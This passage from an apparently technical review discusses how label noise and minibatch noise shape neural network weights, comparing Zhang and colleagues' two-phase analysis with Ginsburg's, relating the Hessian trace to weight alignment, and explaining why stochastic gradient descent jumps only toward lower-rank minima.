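Leaving the lazy regime also takes little movement, only 1% with 10,000 hidden units. To show that the weights can shrink much further, Zhang and colleagues replace the second layer with random oscillations between three fixed values and update the first layer without noise. In this model, the average squared length falls to √η within 1/η² steps. Their analysis of the second phase then assumes that all weights are at most √η and uses gradient descent without label noise. They give ln(1/η)/‖θ‖ as the number of steps needed for alignment, but this must be a time,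 and with steps of size η the number of steps is about 1/η times larger. The proofs therefore cover the two phases separately and don't show that a single algorithm passes from one to the other.

The experiments provide better evidence for the mechanism. In the setting of the theorem, the incoming weights first shrank and then aligned with the target. When Zhang and colleagues turned the label noise on and off every 5,000 steps, the incoming weights shrank only while the noise was on. The outgoing weights oscillated near zero during these periods and settled when the noise stopped. Label noise also shrank the first-layer weights of an image classifier trained on 64 pictures.

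Zhang and colleagues' phases differ from Ginsburg's. In Ginsburg's account, the network first fits the data and then becomes balanced. In theirs, balancing happens mainly in the first phase, and the theory of the second phase starts with weights so small that the network still has to learn its target. But the average equations predict a fast initial fit from the actual starting weights, at a rate of about h/n_in per unit of time, while the noise shrinks the first layer at a rate of only ην². If the network stays close to this fit, both of Zhang and colleagues' phases take place within Ginsburg's second phase.

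The trace of the Hessian explains why shrinking and alignment go together. For inputs with unit variance, it equals

Σ(‖w_i‖² + n_in a_i²).

Among all weights that fit the target, this sum is smallest when every active unit has ‖w_i‖² = n_in a_i² and w_i parallel to θ. Units that point in other directions partly cancel one another, so fitting the same target with them requires larger weights. A drift that lowers the trace therefore both rescales the layers and turns the hidden units.

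### One-way jumps to lower rank

Under weight decay, networks with three or more layers can have local minima of different rank, and noise can also move the weights between them. Corlouer and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Wang and Jacot, which shows that stochastic gradient descent can jump from a higher-rank minimum to a lower-rank one but not back. Random noise added equally to all the weights can instead cause jumps in both directions.

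The asymmetry arises because minibatch noise fades along with the weights. Suppose one singular direction has the same small strength w in all d layers. A minibatch changes w by

−η(λw + gw^(d−1)),

where g is the residual in that direction on the minibatch. If |g| never exceeds G, every minibatch shrinks w once w^(d−2) is below λ/G, provided that the steps are small. For three layers with λ = 0.01 and G = 2, this happens below w = 0.005. No sequence of minibatches can then bring the direction back. Above this level, an unusual run of minibatches can still push w down past it, so jumps to lower rank remain possible. With two layers, w^(d−2) is 1 however small w becomes, so there is no such trap for a pattern that the data support more strongly than weight decay suppresses it.

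This argument holds only for small steps and bounded noise. Under other conditions a collapsed network can escape, as Ersoy and Wiesner observed.

These jumps cross a barrier in the penalised loss and come at random times, unlike the drift along a manifold. They can improve predictions in matrix completion, where gradient descent may stop at a solution of needlessly high rank. But the trap can also remove directions needed to fit the data. These are harder to push below the threshold, because the average gradient counteracts their decline, but the network cannot recover any that fall below it.
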